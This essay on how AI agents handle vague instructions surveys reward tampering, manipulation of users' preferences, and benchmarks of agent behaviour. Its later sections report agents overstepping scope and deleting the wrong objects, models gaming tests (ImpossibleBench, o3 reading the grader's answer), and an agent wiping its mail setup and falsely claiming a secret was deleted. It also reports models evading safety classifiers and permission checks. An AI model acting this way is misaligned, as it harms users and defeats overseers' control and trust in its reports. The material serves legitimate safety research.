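One remedy is to treat the goal's meaning as a fact that the agent's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximize the reward written in an envelope. The agent gains nothing by tampering if the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, or to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. But if the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward.

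For the water agent, the fact could be what the principal had in mind when giving the instruction. If the agent knows that its wording produces "light" regardless, hearing "light" leaves the probability at 0.8. The agent then gets 7.6 from steering and 8.8 from an honest question, so it has a reason to ask honestly.

This works if designers can specify the fact and the agent can reason about it. In the grid world, someone had to decide that the mother's answer counted. A real system would also need definitions of "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal beforehand.

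Protecting the learning process can still leave the agent with a bad goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the paper, imagined an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The agent can't alter that goal, so the process passes both tests, but the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

A second approach lets the goal change and corrects for the agent's influence afterward. In Armstrong's version, an agent that switches from goal u to goal v receives compensation, so that its new utility is

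v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it does not)

Suppose the water agent's present mixture of goals is worth 7.6. The agent can expect 10 if the principal says "light" and 4 if the principal says "heavy". In each case the correction subtracts that amount and adds 7.6. The total is 7.6 either way, so the agent gains nothing by steering the answer.

But it also gains nothing by asking honestly. An answer worth 1.2 to the principal is worth 0 to this agent, so it would skip the question if asking took any effort. Armstrong acknowledges that the method provides only indifference, and that adding any desire to learn would break that indifference. The agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. It may let the mechanism that updates its goals decay, or build other agents that lack one.

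Armstrong and colleagues describe a different correction, which adjusts the learned rewards until the learning process is unriggable. This can produce strange goals. In one example, an answer in favor of R leaves the agent with the reward 1.5R − 0.5R′, where R′ is the rival reward. A water agent with such a goal would get less reward whenever its work also suited someone who wanted heavy water.

Designers can also decide in advance how each question is worded, when it is asked and who answers it, which removes many of the agent's opportunities to steer. A fixed wording may still influence the principal, as the order of questions did in the 1950 survey, but the agent has not chosen it to get an easy goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a related method, decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical situations. But an agent that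 has weeks to influence its principal before the question arrives can still affect the answer, like the agent that creates the next generation first.

When the goal already has a definite meaning before the agent starts learning about it, treating that meaning as a prior fact is the best basis, because it is the only one of these methods that gives the agent a reason to want an accurate answer. Adding fixed questions also helps because they depend less on the agent correctly modeling its own influence.

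### When the principal's values really change

A person's behavior can change while their goal stays the same. For example, a gardener who withdraws a request for heavy water after learning that it harms plants has made a better choice in pursuit of the same goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer a fixed reward from someone who is still learning to pursue it.

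In other cases, the goal itself changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function depend on a cognitive state θ, which the agent's actions can alter. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 at first, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100.

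If the system scores each moment by Bob's reward at that moment, it loses 100 on the first step, recovers the loss on the second and is ahead by the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring everything by Bob's final reward strengthens the incentive to convert him, because his original objection no longer counts.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial reward makes the learning process uninfluenceable, because the system can't change a prior fact. This protects the agent's goal from manipulation but doesn't necessarily protect Bob. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. It may also change him to satisfy his original wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his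 initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their own most careful proposal allows only policies that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, the only such policy is inaction itself. They also point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same, for example if the conversion is instead an education that someone dreads and later values. The mathematics alone therefore can't determine which changes are legitimate.

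Doing nothing is also unhelpful to people who need information before they can form a preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help such people form preferences as well as express them. In its tests with simulated shoppers, the AI models asked questions and showed products, but none explained technical features without being asked.

Recent experiments show that talking with an AI system can shift what people say they value, even when nobody has told the system to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the text, the conversations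 shifted participants' stated priorities away from social values and toward personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reported similar shifts in opinion after spoken conversations. A system with no instruction to persuade shifted people's opinions by 0.37 points on average, compared with having no conversation. Systems told to argue for opposite positions shifted opinions by 0.96 points in one direction and 0.38 in the other.

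A principal's satisfaction afterward is a poor test of whether the agent steered them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot merely listed those products first, compared with 55.5% when it promoted them openly and 40.7% when it concealed its intent. When offered cash instead of the product they had chosen, participants who had talked with the persuasive chatbots valued their choices at least as much as the others did. An agent that measured its success by the principal's later approval could count this kind of steering as good service.

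These experiments show that a system could steer people, though none tested whether it would do so to make its own goal easier. They also show that a system can steer people without any motive to do so, so removing the agent's incentive is only part of the solution.

Someone also has to decide how much influence is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting what a system may do according to people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their preferences may change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses an outside standard, testing whether conversations with AI change people's views in the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policy proposals with one another. Both standards are more flexible than a ban on all influence. But conversation can change meta-preferences too, and a poll about public policy helps little with a private choice between two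 kinds of water.

If the water principal has never formed a view and nothing else they want settles the matter, compensation becomes more attractive. Its main fault was removing the agent's reason to find out what the principal meant, and here there is nothing to find out. The designer can require the agent to ask, fix a wording that describes both kinds of water, and use compensation to make the agent indifferent to the choice. The designer should also test the question on other people, with the two kinds in each order, because an indifferent agent can still push the principal toward one by accident.

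## Testing how current AI agents fill in vague instructions

Most current agents consist of a language model and a *harness*, the software that passes the model its instructions, gives it tools and carries out the actions it selects. These agents don't keep an explicit list of candidate refinements, so researchers can't look up how an agent would interpret "water". Instead, they give agents incomplete instructions and observe what the agents do.

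### What a good test needs

A tester can create a vague instruction by removing a word from a complete one, such as "light" from "fill the tanks with light water". The tester then knows what is missing and which valve is right. The agent should also try the complete instruction in an identical plant, because if it still opens the wrong valve, vagueness did not cause the mistake. The plant must stock both light and heavy water, or the agent could succeed without choosing between them.

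Each question should lower the agent's score slightly, because otherwise an agent that asked about everything would do best. In the payoff table, a perfect answer about the water was worth 1.2, so with a penalty of 0.5 per question, an agent would still gain by asking about the water but not by asking about the color of the tanks.

Agents with the same success rate can behave very differently in the runs where they don't succeed. Suppose three agents each fill the tanks correctly in 80% of runs. In the other 20%, the first asks a question and waits, the second guesses wrong and delivers heavy water to tanks that the staff can drain, and the third guesses wrong and kills a greenhouse full of plants. A good test therefore keeps separate scores for noticing the gap, asking about it, guessing correctly and doing irreversible damage. Noticing is the hardest to score, because an agent that notices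 a gap and guesses anyway may behave exactly like one that saw no gap.

### Acting on the wrong thing

In 2026 an agent that was reportedly working in a test environment deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite this incident as a reason to test how agents handle incomplete instructions for running software systems. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each has a complete instruction as a control and 31 vaguer or riskier versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stay the same while the instruction varies in three ways:

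- how clearly it states what to do
- how exactly it identifies the object, from a full name to "the old one" when several objects fit
- whether it places the work on a contained system or on a shared one, where mistakes affect other people.

A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else, and an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

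| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

All five agents overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. Each agent overstepped in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

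Vagueness about which object to act on did the most harm. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, only 8.6% were, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Vagueness about what to do lowered safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what someone wants done to a particular file, but it can't work out which of four similar files they meant if nothing distinguishes them.

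The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. An agent that weighed the cost of a wrong guess would ask more often on a shared system, and one that followed a conservative rule would act less. The comparison has only two levels, so it is a weaker test than the others, but the result was similar for all five agents.

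How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the environment. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on tasks that changed a single bounded object, such as a branch or a build file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where changing a shared setting affects more than the object in the instruction.

These rates don't predict how often accidents happen at work. Human operators usually know more about their systems than the prompts included, and many companies require approval for risky commands. The models were also small or older. Because only one action counted as correct in each task, the program may have marked down some defensible alternatives.

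### Missing goals and missing rules

The person giving an instruction may also leave out the purpose of the work or a rule about how to do it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these omissions using 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete task asked for a count of the lines in a file. One incomplete version asked for a suitable summary instead, and another named the file without saying what to produce. Other incomplete versions omitted which data source was authoritative for a sales report, or a ban on using certain protected information in a scheduling task.

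The researchers combined five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses and ran every combination three times on every version, for 20,160 runs. An agent completed a task if it produced the required result by the required steps. It complied if it broke none of the rules in the complete version, including rules it had not received. It succeeded only if it did both. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate.

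| What was unclear | Completed | Complied | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
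| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the instructions lacked a clear goal, which a user would notice. When the instructions left out the constraint, agents finished as often as before but violated the constraint in 95.3% of runs. Someone who checked only the finished report or schedule would see nothing wrong.

Not all of these violations should count as bad judgment, since an agent cannot obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. A careful worker might hesitate before opening a file of credentials, but not before using an ordinary-looking data source that is off limits. The 0% is therefore better evidence of the danger of leaving out a rule than of the quality of the agents' guesses. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it gives the agent some sign of a restriction, and agents still broke the constraint in more than half of those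 runs.

Success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of success with vague ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with complete instructions but first when the goal was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the best average on incomplete tasks, was also inconsistent across runs. It succeeded at least once in three tries in 39.9% of cases, but all three times in only 11.0%. Sometimes guessing right could explain this gap, but so could random errors in carrying out the work.

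### What changes when agents can ask

To estimate the value of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same agent on the complete version of that task. If an agent asks in a fraction C of its runs on a task, and those runs would otherwise succeed at rate J and succeed at rate F with complete instructions, its gain is

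C × (F − J)

When the goal was missing, the average gain was 24.1 percentage points. F − J cannot exceed 1, so agents must have asked in at least 24.1% of those runs. When the constraint was missing, the gain was only 3.2 points, mainly because agents seldom asked. They tended to ask when they could not continue, and they could continue without the constraint.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the instruction left out. A real user would answer only the question the agent asked, which might not be the important one. The estimate also leaves out the burden of interrupting the user.

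In their tests, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool called ask_user, which sends questions to a simulated user, and told them to use it to ask for "any missing details". This makes asking easy, but it also hints that details may be missing, and an agent might not have noticed the gap without that hint. This kind of test is therefore a better measure of whether an agent asks useful questions than of whether it would think to ask.

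The harness can also affect how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after analyzing or planning the work. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

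*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies software agents that can question a simulated user once, before they start writing code. It points out that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and that the answers can fill the agent's working context with irrelevant or unusable information. These problems add to the delay that asking causes. The study therefore considers both whether an answer would help and whether the user can give one. For example, a customer may know what a program should do but not which database library it should use.

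### Making the tests pass

Programmers often ask an agent to make a program's tests pass. Tests are small checks that the program gives the right output for certain inputs. An agent can satisfy this coarse goal by fixing the program, but it can also leave the program broken and either delete the failing tests or add code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built a benchmark called ImpossibleBench to measure how often AI agents take shortcuts to pass tests. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. A program that follows the description fails these tests, so any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76%. Some agents edited the tests,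 and others redefined what it meant for two values to be equal.

In ordinary programming tasks, the same code passes the tests and does what the description says, so an agent trained on such tasks may have learned passing the tests as a proxy goal, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. But the conflict between the tests and the description in ImpossibleBench is much easier to see than the difference between light and heavy water, because the agent can read both.

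Some direct evidence shows that an agent can take a shortcut even when it has the information to reject it. In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described how OpenAI's o3 handled a request to speed up a calculation. The model found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. When METR asked whether this kind of solution fitted the user's intentions, o3 said no ten times out of ten. These answers show that o3 did not lack knowledge of what users want, though they don't prove that it considered the user's intentions while it worked.

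### The agent that wiped its mail setup

In a case from early 2026, an agent asked for confirmation and still went badly wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and Ash agreed within limits.

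Ash then revealed that there was a secret, but not what it was, and the researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It suggested some partial solutions, and when the researcher kept pressing, it found that it could reset its entire local email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash checked once more.

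The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail but didn't delete the secret. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. The owner then had to reinstall the mail software, which had taken a long time to set up.

Ash had several milder options. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have asked the researcher to change the password, which would have made the email harmless. It could also have explained that it had no way to delete the message, or asked its owner to delete it on the provider's website or install a tool that could. At the least, it could have asked its owner before the reset. This would have revealed little, since Ash had already disclosed that a secret existed.

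Ash's use of the word "nuclear" suggests it recognized the reset as extreme, and it asked before going ahead. But it asked someone who had no authority over the owner's mail, so its first mistake was about who its principal was. It also failed to check whether resetting the local software would remove a message stored elsewhere. Asking about the goal would not have exposed this, because the researcher's wish was clear.

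Another agent in the study refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email. When asked for the whole email, though, it forwarded it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. It had apparently applied "protect private information" only to requests that mentioned private information. Agents also tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, so an agent that asks a lot may still fail to ask when it matters.

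The study shows that these mistakes can happen with real tools. The researchers were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often they would happen with an ordinary user.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle vague instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The assistant should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, but ask first if a mistake would do too much harm. For agents, the Model Spec adds an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval.

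The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgment. Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and account for the user's unstated standards. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as sending a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If it sees no way to do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard.

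Under both documents, the agent can guess when a mistake would be minor and should ask when it would be serious, which is consistent with the theory of when to ask. By either standard, Ash should have stopped. The documents differ more in whether the limits come from an agreed scope or from the agent's judgment. Users and auditors can check whether an agent stayed within an agreed scope, but the scope is itself an instruction and may omit constraints, as the instructions in *AM-Bench* do. Judgment can cover cases that nobody listed, as long as the agent notices them.

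Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were almost as ready to act on shared systems as on contained ones, which fits neither document. However, their results aren't a fair test of the constitution, because Anthropic published the constitution after releasing Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Measured rates from developers

Developers report some of their own tests in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time when OpenAI removed the safeguards it uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use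 of coding agents and reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior.

This is a large improvement, but the 0% comes from a single kind of test, which OpenAI designed after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A developer can prepare a model for a known failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used other situations. When it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access, Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of simulated runs, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software. It often went out of scope after receiving only automated messages, with no permission from a user. In 27% of cases, it stated that the messages were automated and continued anyway.

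Anthropic's figures come from monitoring its models in use inside the company. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and had more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, Mythos 5.1 had also started other agents with permission checks turned off. For each model, this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

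A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can require many. If a task took 1,000 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an event, about 9.5% of tasks would include at least one. The real figure could be much lower, because the reported rate is an upper limit and the events may cluster in a few tasks. This per-task figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 48%, which is a share of attempts at tasks designed to tempt the model.

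Monitoring also misses many of the mistakes that matter for a coarse goal. A monitor can recognize an agent that disables a permission check, but is less likely to flag one that fills the tanks with the wrong water through a valve it is allowed to open.

The rates above describe the previous generation of models, since both companies have released newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both date from November.

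### Not noticing, or choosing badly

An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions needs a better model of what could vary, while one that notices and guesses anyway needs better judgment about when to stop. Agents in *AM-Bench* mostly seem to have the first problem with missing constraints, since they had little sign that a rule existed and rarely asked. The agent that forwarded the unedited email probably failed to notice too. It had just refused to disclose the number, so it would presumably have refused again if it had noticed that forwarding the email would disclose it.

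Other agents clearly had the relevant information, so telling them more about what was ambiguous would not have helped. Ash called its own plan "nuclear", and Astra sometimes identified a message as automated before acting on it. In tests that followed several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions.

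When an agent acts on the wrong object, it is harder to tell whether it missed the gap in its instructions or noticed it and didn't ask. In the records, these agents pick a plausible object from the surrounding files, which could happen either way. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the other harness as in OpenCode, on the same tasks. It could evidently recognize many of the gaps, so it noticed at least some of the ones it didn't ask about in OpenCode.

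An agent may also notice that an instruction is unclear but not ask about it because it can't identify what is missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions more often as the intended action became less clear, reaching 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level, but it asked in only 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while a very vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about.

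A tester could try to separate the two problems by having the agent list everything the instruction leaves open before it starts. If the list omits the type of water, the agent did not notice the gap, but if the agent lists it and still opens a valve without asking, it chose badly. However, asking for a list is a hint, like the instruction to ask for missing details, and an agent that finds the gap when told to look may miss it in ordinary work. Questioning the agent after the run avoids the hint, but the agent may describe a doubt that did not affect what it did.
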